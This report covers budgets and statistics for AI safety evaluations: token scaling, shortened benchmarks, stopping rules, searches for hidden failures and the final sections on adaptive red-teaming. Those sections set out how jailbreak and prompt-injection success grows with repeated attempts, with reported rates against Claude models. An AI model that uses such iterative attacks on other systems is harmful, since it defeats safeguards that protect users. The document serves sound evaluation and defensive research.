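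AISI also roughly estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These estimates rise faster with task length than the fitted exponent implies, unless the one-minute task takes hundreds of thousands of tokens, so they are a poor basis for setting a budget. The fit may also underestimate how many tokens long tasks need, because it can include only tasks that some agent solved within the test's limits.

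The estimated horizon rose only sevenfold when the token budget rose 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million. If tokens were the only obstacle, the larger budget would have let an agent complete tasks 20 to 70 times as long. Some long tasks probably require skills that the models lack at any budget. The fit also describes the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, and most runs need more.

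A model can use more tokens without becoming less efficient. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates models that take on larger tasks from models that use more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. If token use scales with task length with an exponent of 1, an agent uses the same number of tokens per hour of human work however long the task is. A tester's costs rise in both cases, but an attacker who would otherwise have to pay an expert is worse off only when compute rises relative to the cost of human work.

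### Where extra tokens stop helping

HealthBench shows the clearest plateau: all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing.

McFadyen and colleagues' results with and without feedback support this. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each one was right, and by 9 when it was not. On Terminal-Bench, where an agent can test its own work, the gains were much closer, at 12 points with feedback and 8 without.

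The HealthBench plateau may be partly due to the test itself. A small model, GPT-4o mini, did the grading and may not have given better answers higher scores. The agent software also ended a run after three equivalent answers in a row, and nearly all the HealthBench runs ended that way. Dividing the budget among ten runs helped a great deal on the same benchmark, but that comparison counts the best of many answers, and a patient could not tell which answer was best.

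Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found diminishing returns more widely. When many models' scores were compared with the number of tokens they used, scores plateaued in every release period. But this analysis mostly compares different models, and a model that uses many tokens and scores poorly may just be weaker. The plateau therefore does not show what one model would do with a larger budget. The number of tokens at which scores peaked also generally grew over time.

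METR's researchers instead followed individual agents on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. According to joelbkr, single runs tended to level off, but the best result across runs kept improving as more runs were added, for longer than the researchers had expected.

AISI's results are compatible with diminishing returns. A constant gain per doubling is already a strongly diminishing return, but it can still bring a dangerous task within reach of someone who can afford several more doublings.

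### How large the budget should be

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues that safety tests should consider what a determined attacker could spend. In his Stanford lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), he puts the typical budget of a safety evaluation below $100, whereas a state could easily spend $10 million. In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, Cerruti proposes basing the budget on what an economically rational attacker would pay. For example, a criminal with a 10% chance of stealing $1 million could spend up to $100,000 on the attempt.

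The practical objection is that nobody can spend $10 million on each task. Going from $100 to $10 million takes about 17 doublings, while AISI's increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens was just over four. A developer might also reasonably care more about ordinary use, since most people who misuse a model will have little money, and a company that hosts its own model can notice a customer with a very large bill. The developer loses that safeguard once it publishes the model's weights.

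Falling prices weaken the case for testing only at today's normal budgets. Brown suggests that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a faster drop than typical measured trends. An earlier Epoch AI study, cited by Ruiloba Portilla, found a median price decline of 50-fold a year. At that rate, the same drop would take about 2.4 years. At the 13-fold annual decline in Roodman and Bye's newer estimate, it would take about 3.5 years. Even at these slower rates, a model that stays in use for two years will become much cheaper to misuse than it was when the developer tested it.

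Another approach is to keep raising the budget until the score levels off. METR's original time-horizon study did this, but METR's review notes that the rule gives no stopping point if the score never levels off. For anyone concerned about cost, the source of the RE-Bench example suggests stopping at the amount a human would charge for the same task. This limit works for deciding whether to automate a job, but it is less suitable for a safety test, because an attacker who cannot hire a willing expert may pay more than the expert would charge.

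Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. It is high at very small budgets, where hardly any runs succeed, and rises again at large ones, where most of the extra money goes to runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for an attacker who wants many successes. Suppose 100 runs cost $200 and produce 20 successes with one limit, and cost $800 and produce 28 with a higher one. The cost per success rises from $10 to about $29, so minimizing it would mean choosing the lower limit, even if the eight extra successes include the only solution to the most dangerous task.

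Testing for a release decision should target the budget an attacker would have, because the possible harm depends on what someone could do with the model. Testers can measure performance only up to part of that budget and must estimate the rest. A modest fixed budget can work well for tracking progress. AISI kept its 2.5-million-token cap for this purpose, knowing that it understated the models' abilities, because the cap made results comparable over time and kept time horizons measurable.

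Reporting the whole curve would let readers choose the budget that matters to them, up to the largest one tested. AISI recommends this, as do McFadyen and colleagues, who add that comparisons between model generations should use the same range of budgets. Brown made the same case in June 2026 on the No Priors podcast episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, while discussing a recent essay about the tables of single scores that accompany new models. In an ICML conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown also proposed updating preparedness frameworks, the documents in which developers set out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. According to *The Inference Gap*, such policies and the EU's AI Act both assume that training mainly determines what a model can do. A threshold that does not specify a budget is ambiguous, because the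 same model can be below it at $10 a run and above it at $1,000.

### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets". It aims to raise the budget until the model stops solving new tasks, so that a low score reflects the model's ability rather than the budget limit. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to solve a task if it succeeds in at least two independent runs, which excludes most lucky guesses.

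Looking at why runs ended is an easy first check on whether a token limit may have held the model back. When the models received no feedback, 34% of Terminal-Bench runs used up their tokens, compared with 8% or less on the other four benchmarks, where runs usually ended in repeated answers. More tokens are therefore more likely to help on Terminal-Bench than on the others. METR also checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens.

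A flat curve is still weak evidence when the suite is small. If a model solves no new tasks between 25 million and 50 million tokens in a suite of 71, then by the rule of three, up to about 4% of similar tasks could be solvable only in that range. Curves can also flatten for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it could not get far into the attack, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

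Developers also have to set the minimum again for new models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving at larger budgets. A developer who reuses last year's limit may therefore underestimate the models that have improved most.

### Forecasting from cheaper runs

If success rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget, a tester could fit a line to the results of short runs and extend it to forecast longer ones. AISI is developing methods of this kind but has not yet shown how accurate they are. Extending the line magnifies small errors. If the line is based on scores at 1 million and 2.5 million tokens, and the second score is one point too high, the forecast for 50 million will be more than four points too high. The line must also bend before it reaches 100%, and short runs provide no information about tasks that no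 agent can solve quickly.

Training can also change the curve. *Budget Internalization* (2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning with a fixed limit on answer length. Across six checkpoints, the trained models scored 12 to 47 points higher than the originals at the training limit, but 17 to 35 points lower at the largest budgets tested. A forecast that took its starting score from the trained model and its slope from the original would be much too high.

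Calendar time is harder to save than tokens. Brown points out that the only way to know for certain what an agent can do after a month of work is to run it for a month. Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they got far less time with new models before release than they used to.

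## Spending a fixed budget where it finds most

The budget and the maximum length of each run determine how many runs a tester can do. The best way to divide those runs among the items depends on whether the tester wants to estimate the average failure rate or find as many failures as possible.

Suppose a suite has 1,000 prompts, and the model fails 2% of the time on 50 of them and never on the other 950. Its average failure rate is 0.1%. With 5,000 runs, a tester who runs every prompt five times gets an unbiased estimate of this average, but will see a failure on only about five of the 50 risky prompts. A tester who knew which prompts were risky could run each of them 100 times instead and see failures on about 43. The failure rate in those runs would be about 2%, or 20 times the suite's average.

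Comparing two checkpoints usually requires an average. Before a release, finding failures often matters more, because a developer can fix only the failures it knows about. Choosing fewer items and stopping early mainly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate an average, while repeating the items most likely to fail mainly helps find failures.

### Choosing informative items

Many items in a large suite reveal little about the differences between models, because nearly every model passes them or nearly every model fails them. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams and aptitude tests, puts a number on how informative an item is. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a model passes an item is

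**P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

Here θ is the model's ability, which in a safety test means its general tendency to respond safely. The item's difficulty is b, and its discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. The item's value for measuring θ is its Fisher information:

**I = a² × P × (1 − P)**

The standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information from all the items used.

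If an item has a discrimination of 2 and its difficulty equals the model's ability, the model passes it half the time and the item's information is 1. If an item with the same discrimination is three units easier, the model passes it 99.75% of the time and its information is about 0.01. A tester would need about 100 of the easier items to learn as much about θ as from one well-matched item.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used this theory to make short versions of popular benchmarks:

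1. Collect the results of many earlier models on the full benchmark, and fit the parameters of every item.
2. Sort the items into, say, 100 clusters with similar parameters.
3. Keep the item nearest the centre of each cluster, and give it a weight equal to the cluster's share of the benchmark.
4. Run the new model on these 100 items and take the weighted average of its scores.

The fitted curves also gave predictions of the new model's results on questions it had not been tested on. On MMLU, 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions were enough to estimate a model's score to within about 2 percentage points on average.

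For a model that scores 70%, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen questions would be off by about 3.7 points on average, and it would take about 330 random questions to match the accuracy of the 100 curated ones. Most of the reduction therefore comes from MMLU having far more questions than are needed for a rough estimate. Careful selection cuts the number by a further factor of about three.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) choose test items separately for each model. Their method runs the item that is most informative at the current estimate of the model's ability, updates the estimate, and repeats. Weak models therefore get easier items and strong models get harder ones. They fitted the item parameters to the results of 102 models, then tested six others at 61 to 94 checkpoints each.

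With 50 carefully selected items per benchmark, scores fluctuated about a third as much between checkpoints as with random items, which helps a developer tell whether the latest checkpoint is really worse. The scores also predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark better, with an average error of 8.8 places instead of 15.2. With 500 items, the errors were 8.3 places for selected items and 9.1 for random ones, so careful selection matters most when the budget is very small. The number of items needed for a given precision ranged from about 20 to over 80 within a single training run, so a fixed number would have been more than necessary at some checkpoints or too few at others.

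### Shortened safety suites

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the same adaptive method to six safety benchmarks, using results from 29 to 82 models. They looked for the fewest items needed to rank ten new models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark (a rank correlation of at least 0.9). The last column of the table gives the correlation for the same number of items chosen at random.

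| Benchmark | All items | Adaptive items used | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 (target not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

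Where the adaptive method reached the target, it avoided running 80% to 99.9% of the items. But random selection did slightly better on HarmBench, and on SafetyBench about 560 random items were enough, while the adaptive method fell short even with 3,000. Even on AIR-Bench, random selection matched the adaptive method at about 50 items, less than 1% of the benchmark.

These correlations measure only how the models rank, so they are little help to a developer who has to show that a model fails less than 0.1% of the time.

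### How rare failures drop out

The items that best separate earlier models may be useless for revealing a new model's rare failures. Besides the adaptive method, Spagliardi and colleagues built fixed subsets that exclude any item whose pass-or-fail results had a variance of 0.01 or less across the calibration models. With at most 82 models, a single dissenting result exceeds that limit, so the rule removes exactly the items on which all the models agreed. An item that every earlier model handled safely cannot help to rank those models, but if a new model fails on it, the developer has found a problem that no earlier model had.

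Suppose a new model fails on ten such prompts in AIR-Bench. Running the full suite reveals all ten failures, so someone can investigate each one. A random subset of 100 prompts has about a 16% chance of containing at least one of the ten, and a subset built with the exclusion rule contains none. Either subset could still estimate the average well, because the ten prompts make up less than 0.2% of the suite.

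Adaptive selection has a similar weakness. A very safe model passes most prompts nearly every time, so those prompts have almost no Fisher information and the method rarely picks them. The fitted curve also has to rise with ability, so an item that only the safest models fail gets a discrimination close to zero. Hofmann and colleagues consider it an advantage to avoid such items, because many of them are mislabelled. Their method picked about one mislabelled question in every 10,000, compared with 75 in every 10,000 for random selection. In a safety suite, though, a failure peculiar to one model could look much like a labelling error.

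The fitted parameters can also become outdated. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a test in which the methods were fitted on weaker models and then used to score the strongest 30%. Plain random sampling beat the estimator from *tinyBenchmarks* and every other method except one, which corrects its predictions with a random sample. A developer testing a new frontier model is in much the same position, since all the calibration data come from weaker models.

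Changing the questions seems to matter less. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) reports that very small subsets of a benchmark predicted results on new questions from the same task about as well as on the original ones. However, the subsets reliably distinguished two models only when the models differed considerably.

For a new risk, the tester may have no calibrated item bank. Fitting the parameters takes results from dozens of models, and at $10 a run, testing 30 models once on 100 agent tasks costs $30,000. If the risk depends on a recently acquired skill, older models will all get the same result and the data will not show how the items differ. *Scales++* (2025) needs no earlier results because it has a model annotate each question, then clusters the questions by their annotations. The paper tests this method on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, so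 it is unclear how well it would work for harmful behaviour.

A developer who shortens a suite can guard against some of these problems by adding a new random sample of the excluded items to each run. Over many runs, this will cover most of the excluded items at least once.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Another way to save runs is to start the full suite and stop once the answer is clear. Pilditch has released optstop, a software package that does this while keeping every item eligible and needing no results from earlier models. It relies on credible intervals. A 97% credible interval is a range that contains the true rate with 97% probability, given the data and some starting assumptions.

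The package updates these intervals as results come in, both for single items and for groups, such as one model on one task. Once an interval is narrower than a set width, optstop skips the remaining repeats of that item or ends the test for that group. As a fallback, it stops when further runs barely narrow the interval. The items must come in random order, since otherwise the test might stop after the easy ones.

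Pilditch tested the package in nine settings, combining three types of score (pass or fail, a rating from 0 to 10, and a continuous score) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items, each run ten times. He completed all the runs and then worked out when optstop would have stopped, using a width of 5 percentage points. It would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs, with an average of 81%. The scores at the stopping points differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

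The saving for pass-or-fail scores, which are common in safety tests, was 59% to 84%. Ten repeats per item leave a lot to cut, so a suite with one or two repeats, which is usually the better design for estimating an average, would save less.

### The caution for rare events

The first runs can easily miss a rare success at a dangerous task. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit, so a 5-point limit effectively becomes a 1-point limit.

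The nine-setting experiment never triggered this caution, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data with a true success rate of 0.65%, after raising the caution threshold from 1% to 10%. Without the caution, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With five-fold caution, it stopped after 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. Ten-fold and fifty-fold caution used 1,590 to 1,920 of the 2,000 available runs and improved the estimate very little.

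This is encouraging, but the test did not use the default threshold. With the threshold at 1%, an early estimate as high as 2.7% might not trigger the caution. The caution also does little to protect against much rarer events, because something that happens once in 1,000 runs has a 40% chance of not appearing in 910 runs.

The caution applies only to scores near zero. If a tester scores each safe reply as 1, a model that rarely misbehaves scores close to 100% and optstop treats it as an easy case. Scoring each failure as 1 solves this problem. However, to keep the calculation stable, the package's model for pass-or-fail scores assumes that every item's probability is between 0.25% and 99.75%. It therefore cannot return an average failure rate of 0.01%, regardless of the number of runs.

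Simpler stopping rules can be riskier. *Early Stopping*, a documentation page for UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, explains how testers can add their own rules. One suggested use is to skip an item's remaining repeats once its results have been consistent. An item that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three runs in a row, so a rule that stopped after three passes would usually miss its failures. Inspect logs every skipped run, so a reviewer can see how much testing each item got.

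### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose a developer compares a new checkpoint with the old one after every batch of runs and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. If the two are equally safe, a single check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Ten evenly spaced checks raise that to about 19%, and 20 checks to about 25%, because random variation can produce a significant difference at any of them. If the developer never stopped checking, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

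Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, address this with group sequential testing, a method from clinical trials. The tester fixes the number of checks in advance and uses a stricter threshold at each one than a single test would need. They chose the version that the statistician Stuart Pocock introduced in 1977, which uses the same threshold at every check. With ten checks, a difference has to be significant at about the 1% level at any check, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

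In a test on results from 206 models that process images and text, the method used about 20% of the benchmark's 14,400 items to estimate a model's score to within 2.5 points. For this purpose, a tester could have done about as well by calculating the sample size beforehand.

Sequential testing is more useful when the tester does not know how large a difference to expect. It usually saved at least 60% of the items for pairs of models more than 2 points apart, but typically needed the whole benchmark for pairs less than 1.2 points apart. Overall, it separated 76% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 items, partly because it could use more items when two models were close.

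A developer can also combine stopping rules to screen checkpoints. In one example, Arviv and colleagues stopped testing any model that was clearly below a minimum score and measured the rest to within 2 points. This used 30% of the full budget, compared with 50% without the minimum score. In a safety test, the developer could set a maximum failure rate instead and reject bad checkpoints after a few runs.

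### Tests that allow any number of checks

Pocock's method requires the tester to set the number of checks in advance, and it assumes that average scores roughly follow a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for rare failures. Anytime-valid tests can avoid both the requirement and the assumption. They remain valid however often the tester looks at the results and whenever the tester stops.

Many of these tests work like a series of bets. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model's failure rate is below 1%. The developer starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that the rate is 1% or higher, choosing the stakes as if the true rate were 0.2%. Each clean run multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

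**0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × (0.002/0.01) = 1**

The bet is fair if the failure rate is exactly 1%, and it loses money on average if the rate is higher. In either case, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore stop as soon as the total reaches $20 and conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

If no run fails, the total reaches $20 after 373 runs, and each failure adds about 200 more. A test with a fixed sample size needs only 299 runs to support the same conclusion, but all of them must pass. If one fails, the developer cannot simply add more runs until the result looks better. The extra 74 runs are needed so that the developer can keep testing after a failure.

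The developer can place the opposite bet at the same time to get an early warning if the failure rate is too high. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) uses a pair of bets like this to decide whether a stream of texts comes from a language model. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm, the test stops when either bet has multiplied its money by 2/α. For a 5% chance, each bet has to reach $40 instead of $20 because the two bets split the 5% between them.

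Pilditch's Optstop instead relies on the Bayesian principle that conclusions drawn from the data and fixed starting assumptions do not depend on why the tester stopped. This principle does not guarantee any particular rate of false alarms. In simulations of the package's pass-or-fail model, nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. When the failure rate is near zero, the interval is also narrowest before any failure has appeared, so the rule may stop testing after a lucky run of clean results. Optstop is a reasonable choice for describing performance cheaply, but a developer who has to promise a maximum error rate should use a group sequential or anytime-valid test.

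### Repeating the prompts that look clean

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) show that an average gives little information about which prompts can cause failures. They ran each of the 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts on two small open models five times, and then 150 times in a separate set of runs.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
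| Failure rate with 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate with 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts clean in 5 runs that failed in the 150 | 790 | 214 |

The failure rates hardly changed, but the number of prompts seen to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. At 4.9 cents per short graded run, the price given earlier, five runs of every prompt would cost about $1,400 and 150 runs about $42,000.

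To find the hidden failures for less, Broadwater and Broadwater used the results of the five-run test to decide which clean prompts deserved more runs:

1. Convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and add simple features of the text such as length and readability.
2. Train a classifier to predict failures from these numbers, using only the five-run results.
3. Score each prompt with a classifier that has seen no prompt from the same risk category.
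4. Rank the prompts that had no failures in five runs, and spend the remaining budget on those with the highest scores.

For Qwen, the top-ranked tenth of the clean prompts contained 201 of the 790 hidden failures, or 25.4%, compared with the 10% expected from a random tenth. For Gemma, the top tenth contained 18.7%. Running each prompt in Qwen's top tenth 150 times would cost about $3,600, or about $18 for each prompt newly found to fail. With a random tenth, each one would cost about $46 to find.

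Broadwater and Broadwater also tried a much simpler ranking, which worked almost as well as the classifier. They scored each prompt by its average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed. For Qwen, the top tenth of this ranking contained 2.4 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth, compared with 2.54 times for the classifier. A tester can therefore get most of the benefit by choosing prompts similar to known failures.

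The ranking still missed about three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and more than four-fifths of Gemma's, so a low score is no evidence that a prompt is safe. The ranking also depends on having some failures to learn from. On 313 StrongREJECT prompts without a safety instruction, the top tenth contained only three of 21 hidden failures, and that sample is too small to show whether the ranking helped.

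Grading errors probably account for only a small part of Qwen's hidden failures. The grader agreed with a human on just 80% of 200 replies, but over 150 runs per prompt, it flagged only 3.8% of Gemma's apparently clean prompts, compared with 16% of Qwen's.

### Thompson sampling

A tester can decide after every run what to run next, rather than dividing the budget into two stages. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, balances returning to items that have failed with trying items about which little is known. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) adapted it to agent tests in which some failures do more damage than others.

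1. Describe what is known about each scenario's failure probability with a Beta distribution, Beta(1 + failures, 1 + clean runs).
2. Draw a random value from each scenario's distribution.
3. Multiply the value by the scenario's impact score, and run the scenario with the highest product.
4. Update that scenario's distribution with the result, and repeat.

A scenario that has failed three times in four runs has the distribution Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 67%, so it will often be chosen again. One that has passed four times has Beta(1, 5), with a mean of 17%, and gets fewer runs. For an untested scenario, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be drawn, so it has a good chance of a first run.

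The main version also uses features of each scenario that the tester knows beforehand, such as whether the task involves a payment. A simple statistical model predicts each scenario's failure probability from these features and all the results so far, and the prediction counts as much as two runs of the scenario.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested the method by replaying 824 recorded runs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 70 airline customer-service scenarios from the benchmark τ-bench. Impact scores ranged from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. The table shows the impact-weighted failures each method found, as a share of what it could have found with perfect knowledge of the recorded results.

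| Method | 50 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform spending | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest impact × observed failure rate | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling without scenario features | 81.8% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 runs, Thompson sampling spent 2.8% of the budget on scenarios that never failed in a recorded run, compared with 34.2% for uniform spending. But the simple rule in the second row, which also picked a scenario at random 10% of the time, did nearly as well. Most of the gain at this budget therefore comes from returning to damaging scenarios that have already failed.

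The main reservation about the result is that the score counts the same failure again each time it recurs. The study's cost figures imply that uniform spending found about 22 failures in 50 runs, all in different scenarios, because 50 runs did not cover all 70 scenarios even once. Thompson sampling found about 44, but many of these were probably repeats. Each scenario had about 12 recorded runs, so five high-impact scenarios that always failed would have been enough for a nearly perfect score. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more varied ones.

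For a developer who wants a list of problems to fix, a better score would count only the first failure in each scenario, or the first few if the developer needs to confirm that the failure recurs. Under that score, spreading the budget evenly across scenarios might do better than Thompson sampling when the budget is small.

Failures were also common in this test, occurring in over 40% of runs under uniform spending. If each scenario failed once in 1,000 runs, Thompson sampling would have almost nothing to learn from before the first failure. Until then, it would mostly spread its runs across the scenarios with the highest impact scores.

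### Getting an average from a targeted search

A search that concentrates on likely failures overestimates the failure rate of the whole suite. About 87% of the first 50 runs chosen by Thompson sampling produced failures, roughly twice the rate when runs were spread evenly. Among Qwen's clean prompts, 41% of the top-ranked tenth later failed, compared with 16% of all clean prompts.

A tester can correct for this by recording the chance that each item had of being chosen. If the suite has N items, yᵢ is 1 when item i fails and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the item's chance of selection, then

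**estimated average = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ**

where the sum covers only the items that the tester ran. An item with a one-in-ten chance of selection stands for ten items like it. Importance sampling uses the same idea to correct for drawing replies from a different model.

Suppose a tester with 1,000 prompts runs the 50 that look riskiest and a random tenth of the other 950, once each. Ten of the 50 fail, and so does one of the 95. The raw failure rate is 11 in 145, or 7.6%. The corrected estimate counts each of the ten failures once and the failure among the 95 ten times, which gives 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because one more failure among the 95 would raise it to 3%.

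The formula works only if every item has some chance of selection. If the tester had run only the 50 riskiest prompts, they could not estimate how often the rest fail, however they weighted the results. Thompson sampling is harder to correct because each scenario's chance of selection changes after every run, and the tester has to calculate and record it each time. Averaging the scenarios' failure rates still leaves a bias, because a scenario that passes its first few runs by luck gets few further runs, so its recorded failure rate tends to stay too low.

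It is usually simpler to estimate the average failure rate from a separate set of runs spread evenly over the prompts, and to use the targeted runs only to find failures. For Qwen, five runs per prompt gave an average failure rate within 0.04 percentage points of the rate from 150 runs per prompt.

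## How search effort changes what red-teaming finds

Thompson sampling chooses which existing test item to run next. A red-teamer writes new ones, and in adaptive red-teaming each answer shapes the next attempt:

1. Send the model an attempt at a set goal, such as getting instructions for making a toxin.
2. Collect the model's answer.
3. Have the grader decide whether the answer is a failure or, in some set-ups, score how close it came.
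4. Revise the attempt in light of the answer and the grade, and try again.

A person, a program or another model can revise an adaptive attack. On the same systems, adaptive attacks usually succeed far more often than fixed sets of known attacks.

### What a success rate depends on

A red team's success rate means little unless we know how many attempts it made per goal. Suppose a model fails on 1% of attempts, whatever the goal. A tester who makes one attempt per goal will report a success rate of about 1%, one who makes 100 will report 63%, and one who makes 1,000 will report nearly 100%.

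The stopping rule also matters. If a team stops at its first success and divides one by the number of attempts it made, its estimate for this model will average 4.7%, because lucky early successes produce very high rates. A team that extends its budget until something works will always report a success. The result is interpretable only if the team sets the budget beforehand and counts the searches that found nothing.

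Long searches give the grader more chances to flag a harmless reply by mistake. Adaptive search can make this worse, since the revisions favour whatever scores well, including replies the grader misjudges. A person can catch these errors by reading the few replies counted as successes. Missed harmful replies are harder to fix, because a grader that gives no credit for partial progress leaves the search with no basis for choosing the next revision.

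A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) list the attempt budget and the grader among the factors that determine how often jailbreaks succeed. They call on testers to set attempt budgets in advance and avoid comparing numbers from studies whose methods differ too much.

### How success grows with attempts

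If item i fails with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, the expected share of N items that fail at least once in k attempts is

**success within k attempts = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]**

This share depends on both the average and the spread of the probabilities. Suppose 10% of items fail 5% of the time and the other 90% fail 0.01% of the time, which gives an average of about 0.5%. The table compares this suite with one in which every item has that average probability.

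| Attempts per item | Items that differ | Uniform items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% |
| 100 | 11% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 100% |

In the mixed suite, nearly all the weak items have failed by 100 attempts. The share of items that have failed then grows slowly until there are enough attempts to break the strong ones. A tester who stopped at 100 attempts might conclude that about 90% of the items were safe, although most of those would fail within 10,000 attempts.

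This is hard to predict from the results at 100 attempts. If the strong items never failed, the success rate would be 10% instead of 11% at 100 attempts, and 10% instead of 67% at 10,000.

Testers usually find more failing items by spreading their attempts across many items than by searching a few deeply. In the mixed suite, 10,000 attempts would break about 41 items if the tester made ten on each of 1,000 items, but only about two with 1,000 on each of ten items. Deep searches are more worthwhile when one successful attack can be reused on many requests, or when the attacker learns a lot from each reply.

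### Why the growth often follows a power law

Several research groups have found that success rises with the number of attempts in a regular way:

**−log(average success rate) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ**

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the kind of attack. On any single item, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using data from maths problems and from jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. They explained that the power law appears only in the average across items, when enough items have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. As the number of attempts increases, the easier items contribute almost nothing to the average failure rate, which then depends on progressively harder items.

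For a power law with exponent b, the density of items with success probability p must be proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ when p is close to zero. A smaller b means that more items are very hard to break, so success grows more slowly. Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law. Attackers broke it on every request within their budget, so it had no group of very resistant items to slow the rise in the average success rate.

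Results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 show how much targets can differ in vulnerability. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security company Gray Swan, which used prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every target had been equally vulnerable, at least one of 100 independent attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. Extending the trend between ten and 100 attempts as a power law gives about 82% for 1,000 attempts, though three measurements are too few to show that the law holds here.

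A tester can make such a forecast by fitting a line to the success rates at several budgets. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the items' single-attempt probabilities and use it to calculate how the success rate grows. Items that never failed probably have small probabilities, but the tester doesn't know how small, so the method uses the number of such items to fit the lower end of the distribution. On synthetic data, it estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the line fit, or equally well with 100 to 10,000 times less computing. The result still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. In the mixed suite above, a tester with 100 attempts per item would have seen almost no failures on the strong items, and a smooth curve could easily have misestimated their probabilities.

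More attempts also can't replace testing in the right setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt-injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

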